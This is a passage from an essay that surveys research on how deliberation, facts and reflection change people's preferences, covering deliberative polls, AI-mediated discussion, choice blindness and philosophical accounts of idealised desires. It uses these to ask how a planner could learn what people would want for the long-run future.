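In *How smart is the American voter?*, the political scientist Larry Bartels describes his 1996 study, which applied this approach to the presidential elections from 1972 to 1992. He measured knowledge by interviewers' ratings of how well informed each person seemed. On average, a person's chance of voting for a given candidate differed by about ten percentage points from the estimate for a similar but fully informed person. Many of these differences cancelled out across the electorate, but sitting presidents still did almost five points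 better than they would have with fully informed voters, and Democrats almost two points better. Researchers who later extended the model to turnout found that knowledge mainly made people more likely to vote and firmer in the views they already leaned towards.

Scott Althaus applied a similar method to policy opinions, using national surveys from 1988 and 1992. He estimated that an informed public would be more liberal on some social questions, such as abortion, and warier of expanding the government's role.

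People don't acquire knowledge at random, however. Someone may know a lot about space because she has always wanted people to settle it, and another person of the same age and income might read the same books and still disagree with her. Researchers can adjust for age and income, but not for everything that makes people curious about a subject. They also have to treat the best-informed people in the survey as fully informed. This may be tolerable for an election, but even the best-informed people alive know very little about what a galaxy of digital minds would be like.

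Gilens (2001), in *Political Ignorance and Collective Policy Preferences*, got around the first problem by also running randomised experiments that gave some people a specific fact. People told that the crime rate had been falling were less keen to spend more on prisons, and people told that foreign aid took up a tiny part of the federal budget were less keen to cut it. The facts had the largest effect on people who already knew the most about politics in general. Measures of general knowledge, like the ones Bartels and Althaus used, can therefore miss much of what a specific fact would change.

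The facts did cause these changes, but Gilens chose which facts to give. Someone who learned that crime was falling might have gone back to her first answer if she had then learned that it was still higher than in most rich countries.

### A weekend of discussion

Deliberative polls let people hear arguments on both sides. *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) reports on the best-known recent one, America in One Room. In September 2019, 523 registered voters from across the United States spent a long weekend in Dallas discussing 47 policy proposals in groups of about 13 and questioning experts who disagreed with one another. A control group of 844 people answered the same survey questions without attending.

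Some opinions changed a great deal. Over the weekend, the share of Republicans who wanted the country to take fewer refugees fell from 65% to 34%. Republican support for letting immigrants stay if their parents had brought them illegally as children rose from 36% to 61%. The control group's answers barely changed.

Both parties moved in the same direction on refugees. The share of Democrats who opposed taking fewer grew from 58% to 75%. On the Green New Deal, a plan for large investments in renewable energy and infrastructure, neither party moved much. Republicans' average rating fell from 3.5 to 3.0 out of 10, while Democrats' stayed at about 8.

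People with the strongest views moved too. Republicans who had rated the proposal to cut refugee numbers 10 out of 10 rated it 6.5 on average afterwards. Part of a drop like this may not reflect a real change of opinion, because people's answers vary from day to day and someone who starts at 10 can only move down. Comparing the results with the control group's helps correct for this.

The participants had also agreed to spend a weekend talking about politics with strangers, which many people would refuse to do. In *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024) checked whether the participants were unusually open-minded. Before the event, participants and controls had almost identical views about whether their strongest opponents had good reasons and were thinking clearly. The two groups also scored about the same on five of seven questions about general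 political knowledge. This is reassuring, but the groups could still have differed in ways that nobody measured.

### How long the changes last

The participants went home to a bitter election campaign, and by July 2020, ten months after the weekend, they had moved much of the way back towards their original views. Fishkin and colleagues measured this with a score from liberal to conservative, which combined each person's answers on the 26 proposals that had divided the parties most. Compared with the control group, the weekend had no clear lasting effect on participants' scores.

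However, participants planned to vote for Joe Biden over Donald Trump by a margin of 28.2 points in October 2020, compared with 3.8 points among controls. Fishkin and colleagues think the weekend made people more interested in politics, so they followed the campaign, learned more and voted more in line with their own policy views.

That explanation accounts for only part of the gap. If every extra vote for Biden came from Trump, the gap is equivalent to about 12% of participants changing sides. Fishkin and colleagues estimate that the weekend's effect on policy opinions raised the chance of voting for Biden by about two percentage points overall, and by about six among people with middling views. The other ways they measured in which the weekend might have changed votes had no clear effect on how people planned to vote. They found no sign that dropouts had made the two groups less comparable,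 but with so much of the gap unexplained, some of it may reflect initial differences between the groups.

Opinions lasted better after a later event about how America runs its elections. More than 500 people took part online, and the organisers questioned them and a control group again about three months later. These are some of the results in Helena's *America in One Room*, a summary from the organisation that sponsored the event:

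| Share in favour | Before | After the weekend | Three months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letting people with felony convictions vote once they leave prison | 50% | 65% | 58% |
| Checking a random sample of ballots after each election | 57% | 64% | 64% |
| Ranked-choice voting in congressional primaries | 44% | 53% | 49% |
| Keeping the current system for electing representatives | 46% | 40% | 39% |

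About half of the initial change in opinion on voting after prison remained, as did all of the change on checking ballots. But Helena describes only policy changes that still differed from the control group's after three months, so we can't use these figures to estimate how often opinions last. People in the first event may also have returned to their old views faster because they heard constant arguments about immigration and taxes all year, but few about ballot checks.

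Fishkin and colleagues argue that a return to old opinions doesn't defeat the purpose of a deliberative poll, which is to find out what people think while the arguments are fresh. That is sensible when a government wants advice and can ask again. But a permanent decision about the galaxies would hold people to the opinions they had when the poll ended, even if they later abandoned them.

If participants changed back because they forgot the arguments, their Sunday answers are the better guide to their informed preferences. But if they changed back because they were among old friends again, their new friends in Dallas may have influenced their Sunday answers in the same way.

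### Facts and company

People at a deliberative poll learn facts and spend hours with other people, and either could change their minds. Fishkin and colleagues note that when researchers separated these parts in earlier deliberative polls, people who received only the information changed their opinions little or not at all. Gilens's respondents did change their opinions after hearing a single fact, perhaps because it corrected a specific mistake. A balanced briefing, by contrast, gives people reasons to move in both directions.

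So discussion seems to account for much of the change in opinion. People may take an argument more seriously when they hear it in person, or they may just go along with the group. Robert Luskin and colleagues looked for signs of group pressure in 21 deliberative polls. They examined 2,601 cases, each being one small group's change in opinion on one issue. Opinions within a group became only very slightly more alike. Groups did not regularly become more extreme or move towards the views of their better-educated or richer members.

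Deliberative polls have safeguards that ordinary conversations lack. Moderators raise arguments from both sides, and participants give their final answers in private. In 2005 David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie ran discussions in Colorado without that balance. They put about sixty people from liberal Boulder and conservative Colorado Springs into groups, each drawn from one city. After talking about climate change, affirmative action and same-sex civil unions, the liberal groups became more liberal, the conservative groups became more conservative, and members of each group agreed more with one another.

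The same person could therefore form different opinions depending on who sat at her table. A planner who wanted people's informed preferences about the galaxies would have to decide who should talk with whom. If the environmentalists talked only to one another, they might leave even more certain that every galaxy should stay empty.

Thinking alone before a discussion might reduce the influence of the group. Revel (2026), in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, tested this with 1,173 Americans in 391 small groups. Before the discussion, some talked through their views with a chatbot that structured their thinking without steering them towards an answer, some reflected unaided, and others did not reflect at all. Discussion quality was 0.31 standard deviations higher in the chatbot groups than in those that had not reflected, and 0.27 higher than in those that had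 reflected unaided. The score covers qualities such as how well people justify their claims and whether they treat counterarguments with respect. The result concerns the quality of the discussion more than its outcome, because people can argue more politely and carefully without changing what they want.

### Deliberating about AI

People in Dallas already knew something about taxes and immigration, but many people have barely used AI, so it is a little closer to the galaxies in being unfamiliar. In November 2025 Meta, working with the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026), brought together 319 Americans online to discuss AI glasses, which can record and interpret what the wearer sees.

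Opposition to glasses that record without the wearer's involvement rose from 55% to 73%, while support fell only from 18% to 16%. Most of the rise in opposition was matched by a fall in the share of people who had no opinion or were in the middle. The discussion seems to have given people a view more often than it reversed one, and something similar might happen with the galaxies.

Participants learned more about some topics than others. The share who could correctly describe "frontier AI" rose from 51% to 79%, but the share who could say what kind of data language models use rose only from 12% to 13%. The organisers found that their control group closely resembled the participants at the start, but they did not subtract any change in that group from the changes they report.

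In all ten national samples from Meta's forums between 2023 and 2025, a larger share of people said AI had a positive impact on their lives after deliberating than before. The increases ranged from 1.1 percentage points in South Africa to 11.8 in Turkey. People may like AI more once they understand it. But Meta also sells AI glasses, and although an outside committee vetted the briefings on them, a forum organised by an AI company's critics might not have moved opinion the same way.

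Some preferences were conditional. In another forum that month, 503 people in the United States and India discussed AI agents, programs that carry out tasks for their users. According to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI*, participants were cautious about using agents for medical or financial decisions, but more open to it if users could approve each action before it became final. Someone might likewise accept settlers in a distant galaxy only if inspectors could visit them, and a yes-or-no vote on settlement would not record that condition.

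### Machines that look for agreement

A good moderator can handle only a small group, so some researchers have given the job to AI. In 2024 Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues tested the Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Each member of a small group privately writes an opinion. A language model then drafts statements that the whole group might accept. The members rate and criticise the drafts, and the model produces a revised statement.

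Tessler and colleagues tried this with more than 5,000 people in Britain, on questions about public policy. Participants preferred the model's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time. The mediators were other participants, paid extra for writing popular statements, and professionals might have done better. Opinions within groups also moved closer together, which did not happen when people read one another's views without a mediator.

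These people changed their minds because of other people's opinions and the way the model combined them, without new facts from an expert. Although the model took account of minority criticisms, support for the majority's existing view still increased. A planner can't tell from convergence alone whether people discovered agreement that was already there or were swayed by a well-written compromise.

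Even this takes a lot of people's time. In *Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026), AI agents therefore deliberate on their users' behalf. This would let far more people take part, but an agent can move towards a compromise without the person it represents learning anything or changing her mind. It may trade away her nature preserve for reasons she has never heard. Many people also seem wary of involving AI in deliberation. In one survey experiment, people were less willing to join a deliberation if AI would help to run it.

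The Cosmos Institute's *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?* proposes judging chatbots by whether they influence users' opinions much as a deliberative poll on the same subject would. This standard is better than training chatbots never to change anyone's mind, which could stop people from correcting their mistakes. But if some of the change in a deliberative poll comes from the people participants spend the weekend with, a chatbot that met the standard would reproduce that influence too.

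Another approach is to ask people which changes of mind are improvements. In 2024 Oliver Klingefjord, Ryan Lowe and Joe Edelman asked a representative sample of 500 Americans how a chatbot should respond to difficult requests, such as one for advice about an abortion. An AI interviewer asked each person what they thought mattered in that situation and wrote a short description of the value behind their answer. Other participants then read about someone who had moved from one value to another and said whether that person had become wiser. These judgments form a *moral graph*, in which arrows point from each value to those that participants judged wiser.

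About 89% of participants felt the process represented them well, and about the same share thought the final graph was fair even if their own value did not rank first. Values from people with relevant experience, such as women who had themselves sought advice about abortion, often ranked high although those people had no extra votes.

This comes closer than an opinion poll to what Yudkowsky wanted an AI to predict. But the study had no control group, and the participants were judging changes in other people. Someone can agree that a stranger became wiser by caring less about winning arguments without changing how they argue themselves. The interviewer's wording could also have made some values sound wiser than others.

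### People who see their own contradictions

A person can also learn that her own answers conflict. Suppose a lottery has 100 tickets and someone faces these two choices:

| | Tickets 1–89 | Ticket 90 | Tickets 91–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice 1, safe | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Choice 1, risky | $1 million | nothing | $5 million |
| Choice 2, safe | nothing | $1 million | $1 million |
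| Choice 2, risky | nothing | nothing | $5 million |

The economist Maurice Allais observed in 1953 that many people take the safe option in the first choice and the risky option in the second. But within each choice, the first 89 tickets pay the same whichever option a person takes, and the other 11 tickets offer the same prizes in both choices. Anyone who ignores tickets that their decision can't affect must therefore choose safe both times or risky both times. Harsanyi's theorem depends on people ignoring outcomes that their decision can't affect.

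Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky gave choices like these to a few dozen students in 1974, then showed them written arguments for and against the rule. Most of those who had broken it kept their original answers. In earlier research, business executives had been more willing to change their answers after discussing them with the experimenter, but Slovic and Tversky suspected that the experimenter had pressured them.

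In more recent experiments, people seem more willing to change their choices. Kirby Nielsen and John Rehbeck (2022) first asked participants in a laboratory which general rules they wanted their choices to follow, with money at stake. Most picked the standard rules and far fewer picked the opposite rules, so they weren't just agreeing with whatever they read. Participants then chose between lotteries. When a choice broke a rule they had picked, they could change the choice, drop the rule or leave both as they were. They changed the choice much more often than they dropped the rule.

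Daniel Benjamin, Mark Fontana and Miles Kimball asked 596 Cornell students how they would invest for retirement, pointed out inconsistencies in their answers and let them reconsider. The revised answers were more consistent, and on average the students became more willing to take risks. However, the choices were hypothetical, and the students may have assumed that the researchers wanted them to fix the inconsistencies.

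These results are less contradictory than they look, because Slovic and Tversky's students read cases both for and against the rule, while Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants had already said they wanted to follow it. Many people seem to dislike inconsistency once they notice it, but what they count as inconsistent depends partly on how somebody explains it.

People can usually repair a contradiction in more than one way. In the lottery example, a person could choose the safe option both times or the risky option both times, and she has no logical reason to prefer one to the other. The difference could be enormous for the long-run future, because a population that became a little more willing to take risks might give up a guaranteed common-sense utopia for a small chance of something far better.

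### Defending answers they never gave

People may not notice when somebody changes their answers, an effect called *choice blindness*. In 2012 Lars Hall, Petter Johansson and Thomas Strandberg asked 160 people in Sweden to rate their agreement with moral statements. A hidden patch on the form then replaced two statements with their opposites, so that someone who had agreed with a statement now appeared to have rejected it. The researchers asked participants to read out their answers and explain them. Sixty-nine percent accepted at least one reversed answer, and about half of all participants argued clearly for the opposite of what they had first said.

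The same group repeated the trick during the 2010 Swedish election campaign. They secretly altered people's answers on issues that divided left from right, so that each person's total fell on the opposite side. Participants noticed no more than 22% of the changes, and 92% accepted the altered total as a summary of their views. Afterwards 48% were open to switching sides, compared with at most 10% in ordinary polls.

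Later work has confirmed the basic effect, but not all of its consequences. In 2018 Strandberg and colleagues found that people's political attitudes shifted towards the false answers and that part of the shift remained a week later. A team in Argentina also got people to accept false answers but found no change in how they intended to vote. Its participants were less confident about the altered answers even when they hadn't noticed the alteration, and they were much harder to fool about views they held confidently. When Claire Petitmengin and colleagues had an interviewer help people recall in detail how they had chosen between photographs of faces, about 80% noticed that their chosen photograph had been swapped.

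So people can have real preferences and still defend false reports of them. This is a problem for a planner who hopes to check a plan by asking people whether they endorse it and why. If a computer error recorded the environmentalist as a supporter of settlement, she would probably notice. But if the same error happened to someone who had never thought about the galaxies before the survey, she might sincerely explain why she had always wanted people to settle them.

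### What people say about a perfect world

Very few researchers have asked people directly what future they would want if nothing stood in the way. Matthew Hornsey and colleagues (2018) asked more than 8,000 people in over twenty countries how much happiness, freedom, intelligence and other good things they would want for themselves in a perfect world. On most scales, the typical answer was about 70–80% of the maximum. The median ideal lifespan was 90 years, rising to 120 when people imagined a pill that would keep them young forever. Answers were more modest in places such as China and Japan, where the researchers expected people to value balance more and to see good and bad as connected.

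If these answers express what people really want, MacAskill and Moorhouse's narrow target describes it poorly. A few star systems could give everyone alive 120 good years. But people may have picked numbers close to the lifespans they know. A healthy 119-year-old might well ask for another year, and then another. The survey recorded people's first answers and gave them no chance to discuss the subject.

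Lucius Caviola and colleagues (2022) asked about whole populations in nine experiments with 5,776 participants. Participants thought it was good to create happy people and bad to create unhappy ones. They thought a world was good overall only if it had more happy people than unhappy ones. They cared about both total and average happiness, which can conflict.

In a world of 1,000 people whose wellbeing is −100 each, adding 1,000 people at −50 raises the average to −75 but lowers the total from −100,000 to −150,000. In cases like this, participants tended to prefer adding the new people, even though the new people would all suffer. Participants gave more weight to the total when the researchers encouraged them to reflect.

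This is one of the few experiments in which people thought harder about the kind of question a plan for the galaxies would have to answer. The change could matter a great deal, because someone who cares about total happiness has a reason to fill every galaxy with happy people, while someone who cares only about the average may be content with one happy planet. But the participants reflected for only minutes, and asking people to think again can itself suggest that their first answer was wrong.

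In 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technology, put a survey about superintelligence on its website. More than 10,000 people answered, and a clear majority wanted life to spread through the cosmos. Respondents had chosen to visit the site and take the survey, so they were probably much keener on space and AI than most people, and the large sample does not correct for this.

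### From policies to galaxies

When people deliberate about refugees or electricity, they can learn facts from experts and draw on their own experience of neighbours and bills. Experts could also correct some mistakes about the galaxies, such as how many of them spacecraft could reach. In Yudkowsky's example, this is like helping Fred find out which box holds the diamond. But no expert could tell Fred what it is like to be a happiness machine, and if he were a hunter-gatherer choosing an AI's code, a weekend would be far too short to teach him what he needed to know.

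People may also struggle to imagine even a fairly near future. Participants in the forum on AI glasses answered the same questions about today and about a world ten years from now in which most people wear the glasses. After deliberating, 16.0% supported automatic recording today and 16.2% supported it in the future scenario. Support for leaving control to the wearer was 85.5% for today and 82.6% for the future. Participants may have had settled values about privacy, or they may have failed to imagine how the future would differ from the present.

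The evidence from policy questions gives a planner strong reason not to treat first answers as final. A weekend of deliberation in Dallas cut Republican support for taking fewer refugees by 31 points. If deliberation moved opinion about settling the galaxies by even half as much, a 60% majority in favor could become a minority. But the evidence barely indicates which way opinion would move, and if the changes faded as they did after Dallas, the majority might return within a year.

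People could get relevant experience by settling one or two nearby star systems, waiting a few centuries and then asking again. The settlers would know far more than anyone does now about what such a life is like. But they might approve of it partly because they had grown up with it. Familiarity might lead their descendants to vote to settle everything else, just as it would now lead many people on Earth to vote against settlement.

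## Whether there is a fact about what a person would want on reflection, and whether it should count

A planner could settle a few star systems, wait some centuries and ask the settlers what they want, but nobody can ask a person what she would want if she knew every relevant fact and had finished thinking. Yudkowsky's proposal requires predicting the answer for billions of people, and problems arise even for one. Suppose Ines, an environmentalist, wants every galaxy left empty. What she would want after full reflection might depend on how she reflected. Even if every way of reflecting led her to the same preference, she might see no reason to adopt it.

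### Four ways to improve a person's wants

Several philosophers have tied what is good for a person to what she would want in better conditions, though they chose different conditions. They did so because the simplest theory, that her good is whatever she wants, fails when she is misinformed. A woman who mistakes a glass of bleach for water wants to drink it, but drinking it would not be good for her.

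Henry Sidgwick considered an early version of this idea in the nineteenth century. On this view, a person's future good is what he would want now if he accurately foresaw and fully imagined the consequences of everything he could do. The account assumes better foresight and imagination but sets no standard for what he should want.

In 1979 Richard Brandt described a procedure he called *cognitive psychotherapy*, in which a person repeatedly brings the relevant information to mind, as vividly as possible and at a suitable time. Brandt counts a desire as rational if it would survive this procedure. A fact is relevant if thinking about it would change what the person wants. Brandt allows only information supported by the science and public evidence of the person's day, together with logic. For example, a woman who was bitten by a dog in childhood may still dread every dog. Her dread is irrational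 by this standard if it would fade once she kept reminding herself how rarely dogs bite.

A desire can also fade because repetition wears it down. The book chapter *Brandt's Instrumentalism* argues that Brandt confuses conditioning with reasoning, and so separates healthy desires from unhealthy ones instead of rational desires from irrational ones. The confusion also matters when a desire survives, because a prejudice learned very early might withstand any amount of repetition.

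Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, separates the person who gets the information from the person who needs the advice. In his example, Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill in a foreign country, craves milk. He doesn't know that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him worse. Railton imagines Lonnie-Plus, who has complete and vivid knowledge of Lonnie's body, mind, history and surroundings, and who never reasons badly about how to reach a goal. Railton asks what Lonnie-Plus would want himself to want if he were in Lonnie's position. The answer is probably clear fluids.

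The question has this odd form because a perfectly informed person's own wants can be useless to anyone else. Lonnie-Plus, who already knows everything, has no wish to learn more, but he might well want Lonnie to.

In 1989, David Lewis took valuing something to mean wanting to want it. An addict may want a drug but wish he didn't, in which case he doesn't value it. On Lewis's view, something is a value if people would value it once they had imagined it as fully as possible.

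These accounts could give Ines different answers. Brandt would have her dwell on what scientists know about galaxies until her wants stopped changing. Lewis would have her imagine an empty galaxy as fully as she could, then ask whether she was glad to want it empty. Railton's adviser would know far more than scientists do today, including what it is like to live in a settled galaxy.

### The form in which the facts arrive

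The facts have to reach Ines in some form, such as sentences, pictures or numbers. Velleman (1988), in *Brandt's Definition of Good*, objects that people can represent the same facts in many ways, with different effects on desire. A film of children playing on a settled planet might make Ines favour settlement, while a table of population figures for the same planet might not. Asking for the most vivid version does not solve this, because a film of a silent, untouched nebula could be just as vivid.

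Imagining something vividly can also mislead. Allan Gibbard pointed out that someone who vividly pictured the other diners' insides might lose all desire to eat in company. Hardly anyone would conclude from this that dinner parties are bad for him.

One reply is to give Ines every representation. This would remove some differences, since a person who sees that two descriptions fit the same facts can stop reacting to their wording. But someone would still have to decide how long she spent on each film and which she saw last.

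Velleman's objection is also weaker where people's wants barely depend on how the facts are presented. Lonnie would choose water over milk whether he learned about dehydration from a doctor, a diagram or a leaflet, and many everyday questions have similarly clear answers. The objection is more serious for the galaxies, which Ines knows only through descriptions and pictures.

### Whether one adviser could know every life

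An adviser who helps Ines choose between lives has to compare them. In 1994 David Sobel argued that a person can judge some lives only by living them, and that living one may make it impossible to experience another properly. Suppose Ines could either be a ranger who has never heard of digital minds or spend her life among them. Once she has lived among digital minds, she can no longer find out what the ranger's life is like for someone who has never heard of them.

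The best remedy Sobel could find was to give the adviser amnesia, so that she forgets each life before living the next and recovers all the memories at the end. But remembering what innocence was like doesn't make her innocent again, and recovering thousands of lives at once might drive her mad. She might also see ordinary Ines as people see someone with severe brain damage, and decide that Ines would be better off dead.

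Connie Rosati made a related objection in 1995. As Norlin (1995) explains in a review, Rosati thinks a person's good must connect with what that person cares about. An adviser who had absorbed thousands of outlooks might have no single outlook from which to compare them, and might no longer resemble Ines enough for the adviser's approval to matter to Ines.

Railton has an answer to the case of the adviser who thinks Ines is better off dead. The adviser must say what she would want in Ines's position, rather than judge an ordinary life by her own high standards. Railton admits that an adviser may be psychologically unable to put her own situation aside, but he treats this as a measurement problem, since giving someone enough information to reveal her interests may also change them. Asking people about their ordinary preferences can change those too, and he concludes that researchers should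 be careful, not that people have no interests to measure.

Railton need not worry much about this, because he doesn't think the adviser's opinion makes anything good. The facts about Lonnie's body and circumstances make water good for him, and Lonnie-Plus merely recognises this. Railton compares Lonnie-Plus to a physicist who knows all the relevant laws and gives some pattern of radioactive decay a one-in-five chance. The physicist's judgment doesn't make the chance one in five.

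The comparison is convincing for Lonnie because someone can check the advice. Another dehydrated traveller, Tad, drinks clear fluids and perks up, while Lonnie drinks milk and stays listless. No similar test exists for Ines's wishes about galaxies she will never visit. Railton's account is also about what is good *for* a person, which he keeps separate from moral goodness. An adviser who knew exactly which life would suit Ines best would still have to decide what she should want for everybody else.

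A different reply, based on Nick Bostrom's idea of a moral parliament, replaces the single adviser with many versions of Ines, who start reflecting at different ages, follow different paths, and vote and trade with one another. None of them has to live every life. But combining their preferences raises the same problem within one person as combining the preferences of many people. Someone must decide which versions get a seat and how much the ranger's strong feelings count against the city-dweller's. If most of the paths drove Ines mad, choosing versions at random would give control to those who had gone mad.

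Sobel and Rosati were criticizing a definition of a person's good, and a definition has to hold in every case. A planner who only wants a better guess than Ines's first answer can accept an adviser who knows a hundred lives imperfectly. How much imperfection the planner can accept depends on whether Ines could later reverse the plan.

### Why improve wants before consulting them

In *Why idealize?*, Enoch (2005) objects to theories on which a person's wants make things valuable for her. If they do, it is unclear why anyone should improve her wants before consulting them. Enoch compares this to checking a watch's battery before relying on the watch, which people do because the time does not depend on the watch. If the watch's reading *made* it that time, every reading would be correct, and a flat battery wouldn't matter.

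*Why We Need to Idealize Ethics* (2006), a blog post, gives one reason to idealize. If whatever a person approves of now is automatically right for her, she can't be mistaken, so moral progress is impossible and reflection is a waste of time. This is a good reason to want a theory that allows for mistakes, but someone who accepts it could equally conclude that value does not depend on wants at all, which is closer to what Enoch believes.

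Sobel's reply to Enoch is stronger. The woman wanted water and mistook the bleach in her glass for it, so correcting her belief lets her respond to the drink as it really is. This justifies idealising without assuming any value beyond what she wants. Enoch was not persuaded and replied in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*.

Other defenders compare value with colour. Perhaps a red car is red because of how it looks to people in daylight, so it is still red when it looks different under an orange street lamp. The comparison shows that a fact can depend on some of people's responses without depending on all of them. But while people broadly agree that daylight is the right condition for judging a car's colour, they have no similar agreement about the right condition for judging what the long-run future should be like.

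Sobel's reply covers only some of the improvements that philosophers propose. It explains why Ines should know what an empty galaxy is like, but not why her idealised self should be calmer, kinder or more consistent than she is, or should think for a thousand years instead of ten.

### Carlsmith's three problems

Joe Carlsmith once leaned towards the view that a person should value whatever an idealised version of her would value. In a 2021 essay, he explained why he doubted that this could give anyone an authoritative standard.

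Most of Carlsmith's examples that look like simple mistakes are more complicated. Alfred wants his new puppy to be happy and only needs to learn that it is a robot with no feelings. Denny would rather buy a grand piano than give $10,000 to a malaria charity, but he would choose the charity if he vividly imagined the lives it would save. Someone has to decide whether imagining them improves his judgment or just overwhelms it. Harriet wants a colleague to suffer and wishes she didn't, so someone has to decide whether her wish outranks her desire, though she has both. Carlsmith suspects that the theory gets much of its appeal from cases like Alfred's.

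People are guided by habits, feelings and principles that often conflict. If they instead had explicit goals stored in their heads, as a simple machine might, an AI could make them cleverer without changing those goals. But the idealisation is supposed to turn people's conflicting habits, feelings and principles into definite values, so it can't use those values as a guide along the way.

*Indeterminacy* is the problem that different reasonable ways of improving a person could give her different values. Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. This "galaxy Joe" wants to fill the world with patterns of light bouncing between tiny machines. He can't explain why to ordinary Joe, except to say that it is a little like happiness and a little like abstract jazz. Ordinary Joe would prefer a field of happy puppies, which galaxy Joe says would be a terrible mistake.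 Ordinary Joe has no obvious way to find out whether galaxy Joe has discovered something precious or gone wrong.

Smaller changes raise the same doubt. Suppose a novel contains no falsehoods but turns most of its readers into egoists. An altruist who was converted by it would have called it brainwashing beforehand, but would now say that it had opened her eyes.

The order in which a person learns things could also affect what she would want on reflection. Philosophers call this *path dependence*. Ines could read twenty books in about 2.4 billion billion orders. Suppose she will hear the same stories about people whatever the order, but tends to dismiss those that don't fit what she already thinks. If she hears a hundred stories of kindness first, she may treat later stories of cruelty as exceptions and welcome the idea of more people. If she hears the stories of cruelty first, she may want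 the galaxies empty more than ever.

Railton had noticed this difficulty. He suggested that one could reach complete knowledge through many small changes in belief, each with a fairly predictable effect on desire, but he called it "a big 'if'" whether their order would affect the final desires. He also thought that people with similar beliefs tend to have similar desires, which would ease the difficulty if complete knowledge gave every version of Ines the same beliefs. But people often choose their careers first and pick up the matching beliefs later, so the similarity may not show that beliefs determine desires.

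Choosing the right way to idealise leads to *circularity*. The method Ines prefers now may not settle the choice, because she may be torn between methods. Telling her to choose by the best method would be like telling a divided committee to pick a voting rule by using the best voting rule. She may also prefer a bad method. If she consulted only other environmentalists, for example, that would leave every mistake they shared uncorrected.

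A person could instead use whichever method her idealised self would choose, but she needs a method to find out who that self is. Requiring the idealised self to approve of the method that produced her doesn't help much. Someone whom a cult had brainwashed into loving paperclips would probably approve of the brainwashing, because it had led her to love paperclips.

Adding more checks doesn't give Ines a natural place to stop. Ten copies of her could examine every step for a thousand years. A hundred copies could then examine their work for a billion years, and another group could examine theirs. Carlsmith compares this to a game in which the winner names the largest number.

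*Passivity* is the problem of always looking elsewhere for the answer. Suppose Ines's rule is to do whatever she would do with full information, and she then becomes fully informed. She now has to work out what she herself would do, but that depends on what she decides. She can avoid this circularity only by making a decision that isn't a prediction of another decision.

Carlsmith concludes that a person must partly create her values by choosing them. He tells of a friend who worried that his idealised self might turn out to be like Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. Carlsmith answers that the friend could refuse to follow that self. The friend can treat what he would become as one more fact to respond to, and he can take advice from his hypothetical selves without being bound by it. Carlsmith admits that he hasn't worked out how such a choice could avoid being arbitrary.

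None of this proves that different methods of reflection would lead Ines to different conclusions. Carlsmith allows that all the reasonable methods might agree, and nobody has tested whether they would. But if some of her values depend on choices she has not yet made, an AI could only predict what she would choose in particular circumstances, and somebody would have to pick those circumstances.

### Seven small steps

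A person might approve of every change she makes to herself and still end up somewhere she would have hated. Armstrong (2013), in *Mahatma Armstrong*, gives a deliberately absurd example with himself as the subject:

1. Armstrong 1 wants to care more about other people.
2. Armstrong 2 makes himself perfectly altruistic towards humans and more altruistic towards animals.
3. Armstrong 3 sees no reason to favour humans, and cares equally about all sentient creatures.
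4. Armstrong 4 finds "sentient" too vague, and cares about all living things.
5. Armstrong 5 finds "living" too vague as well, and decides to value everything worthwhile, including art.
6. Armstrong 6 finds beauty in everything, so he values everything.
7. Armstrong 7 notices that animals eat one another and destroy valuable rocks. He decides to wipe out all life and keep the remaining objects in stasis.

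Each version of Armstrong makes the next because of something that version cares about. Armstrong claims only that something like this could happen, not that it would. He also denies that Armstrong 7's values would deserve respect just for having grown out of his own, since enough torture could probably make him accept any values, and those would have grown out of his own too.

Several of the steps rely on bad reasoning. A category can be useful even if its edge is vague, and a decision to value everything worthwhile has almost no content. A version of Armstrong who became cleverer as well as kinder should notice these problems. So the story is poor evidence about where good reflection leads, though it does show that approval at every step doesn't guarantee an endpoint acceptable to the person who started.

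It is also hard to say where he went wrong. In a comment under the post, Yudkowsky imagined an AI that accepts the story as an example of what not to do, then asks which step to forbid first and by what general rule. One reader picked the first step and another the last. A third was reminded of an eighteenth-century man who opposes rights for black people because the same reasons would also justify rights for women. That man would have been mistaken to treat this implication as an objection, even though he had identified it correctly.

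Even if every path ended in the same place, Ines would need to know why. Armstrong suggests that if a vast number of starting points lead to a few endpoints, the process may determine the result more than the person's original values do. A reader replied that good problem-solving methods often lead from many starting points to a few solutions. Both could be right, since a good argument might lead every path to the same place, but so might the same mistake.

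### When the two selves disagree

Suppose Ines wants the galaxies empty, but an AI predicts that an idealised Ines would want them full of happy people. The AI explains why, and Ines still wants them empty.

One rule is that her present choice prevails. People have some reason to protect the values they have now. In a thought experiment that erratio describes on the forum LessWrong, someone offers Gandhi a pill that would make murder seem acceptable but leave his other values unchanged. He refuses because he doesn't want his future self to do things he now finds abhorrent. It would be strange to say that he can't judge the pill until he has taken it.

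But the same rule would let Lonnie drink his milk. It is also harder to defend when the choice is about galaxies rather than drinks, because a common reason for letting people make their own mistakes is that they mostly bear the consequences, and Ines would be deciding for enormous numbers of others.

Under the opposite rule, the idealised self prevails. This works well when Ines would thank the planner as soon as she saw the facts, but badly when her idealised self has grown so vast that it is a stranger to her. According to *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good*, theories that base a person's good on her desires rest on the intuition that the goals by which anyone judges her life must not be completely alien to her own. A planner who overruled Ines for the sake of goals she found incomprehensible could no longer appeal to that intuition.

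Rosati objected that these theories identify a person with the motives she happens to have, though she may hold ideals that conflict with them. Ines might wish she were more curious about other ways of living but feel no curiosity. Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, replies that a person's ideals are part of what motivates her. If so, the idealised self can inherit them, and its judgments can have more authority. But somebody still has to decide how much Ines's wish to be curious counts against her dislike of settlers, which is the difficulty Carlsmith found with Harriet.

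A middle rule would let the planner act only on changes that Ines would accept once someone had explained them. She would accept clear fluids in Lonnie's position, and Gandhi would refuse the pill. In Yudkowsky's terms, the rule allows only changes at a short distance.

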